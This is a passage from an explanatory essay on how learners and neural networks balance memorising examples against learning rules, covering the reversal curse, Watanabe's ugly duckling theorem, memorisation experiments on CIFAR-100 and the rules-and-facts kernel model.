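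A learner that puts off generalising also misses the benefit of the rule in the meantime. In Han and McClelland's chess experiment, for example, people who relied on a single ranking scored higher.

For neural networks, the argument has a further weakness, because a fact stored in the weights may not be available for later generalisation. In the reversal curse, models fine-tuned on sentences of the form "A is B" failed to infer "B is A", though this was easy with the original sentences in the prompt. In grokking, the network kept seeing the training examples throughout, so its shift from memorising to a rule doesn't show that it could have learned the rule from its memories alone. Reconsidering seems to depend on keeping the examples themselves, which creates a privacy risk when they contain personal data.

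Nothing forces a learner to choose, however. It can act on a rule and keep the examples in case the rule fails.

### Close in which features?

All of these arguments rely on some measure of closeness, and every such measure depends on assumptions. In the 1960s, Satosi Watanabe proved what he called the theorem of the ugly duckling, which says that if every possible property counts equally, every pair of different things has the same number of properties in common. For example, a chihuahua, a husky, a German Shepherd and a cat can be grouped in 16 possible ways. If each group counts as a property, any two of the animals share exactly four properties. By this count, the husky is as similar to the cat as it is to the German Shepherd.

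Something therefore has to determine which properties matter. Hasson and colleagues note that a set of 10,000 face pictures can be divided in an astronomical number of ways, but only a few, such as by identity or age, are useful. In their account, the objective, meaning whatever the learner's training or environment rewards, determines which ones. Feldman likewise says that the "kinds" in his theory depend on how the learner represents its inputs and needn't match human categories.

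Feldman and Zhang found that networks adjust their internal features as they memorise. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, then kept its internal features fixed and retrained only its last layer on random samples. Only 38 pictures then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The fixed features had already placed odd pictures close to ordinary members of their class. These networks seem to memorise an exception largely by changing which pictures it is close to.

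A cautious learner with the wrong features will make confident mistakes. The film-review network, for instance, relied too heavily on the word "film". A rule to abstain on unfamiliar inputs might not have helped, because the reviews were familiar by the features the network relied on. They used ordinary words, and its training set was full of reviews containing "film".

More data can correct the features only if it includes cases where the right and wrong features lead to different predictions. A learner that stays with familiar cases, and has no one to show it others, is unlikely to encounter such cases.

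### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

The arguments so far often treat following a rule and remembering examples as alternatives. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, work out when a single network can do both. Each training input is a list of *d* random numbers, **x**. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule:

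$$y = \text{sign}\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}_\star \cdot \mathbf{x}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where **w**<sub>⋆</sub> is a fixed list of weights that the learner doesn't know. With probability ε, the label is a random +1 or −1, which represents an arbitrary fact. Nobody tells the learner which labels are which. It has to apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the random labels.

A linear model, which can only add up weighted inputs, can't do both well. If it matched the rule exactly, it would get half of the random labels wrong. A kernel model, with its fixed measure of similarity between inputs, has more room. For large *d*, Farné and colleagues show that a broad class of these similarity measures behaves like

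$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

where ρ is the overlap between two inputs. It equals 1 when they are identical and is close to 0 when they are unrelated.

Two inputs with an overlap of 0.05 affect each other with a strength of 0.05μ<sub>1</sub>² through the first term, but only 0.0025μ<sub>⋆</sub>² through the second. Over many examples, the small effects in the first term add up to the rule. An input overlaps completely with itself, so the second term can store its label while hardly changing the predictions for other inputs.

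The best balance depends on how many facts there are. For a model trained to minimise squared error, the ideal ratio is

$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} = \left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)^{-1/2}$$

This gives an ideal ratio of 1.03 when a tenth of the labels are random and 0.44 when half are, so the second term needs a larger share when there are more facts to recall. At the ideal ratio, the model recalls every fact and applies the rule as well as any model in this class can. With a higher ratio, it needs a penalty on its weights to learn the rule equally well, and the penalty makes it forget some facts. With a lower ratio, it recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

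Memorising can add little error in this setting. With a tenth of the labels random and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, a model with the ideal ratio misapplies the rule to 20.84 per cent of new inputs. The lowest error possible for any learner, even one that did not try to store the facts, is 20.08 per cent. The difference matters more with large datasets, because the kernel model eventually needs four times as much data to halve its error, while the best possible learner needs only twice as much.

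Farné and colleagues then tried networks that learn their own features. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels on 1,228 pictures of cars. They trained each network, froze its features, and refitted the last layer with penalties of different strengths. With random, untrained features, the version best at telling cats from dogs failed to reproduce many of the car labels. With features learned by a four-layer network, the best version reproduced all of them.

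The pictures made this easier than many real cases. Every fact was about a car and every case for the rule was a cat or a dog, so a network could learn from the picture itself when to look up a label. Irregular verbs have no such signal, since *sing* looks much like the regular verb *ping*. The theory covers exceptions that look like any other input, but only for models with fixed features.
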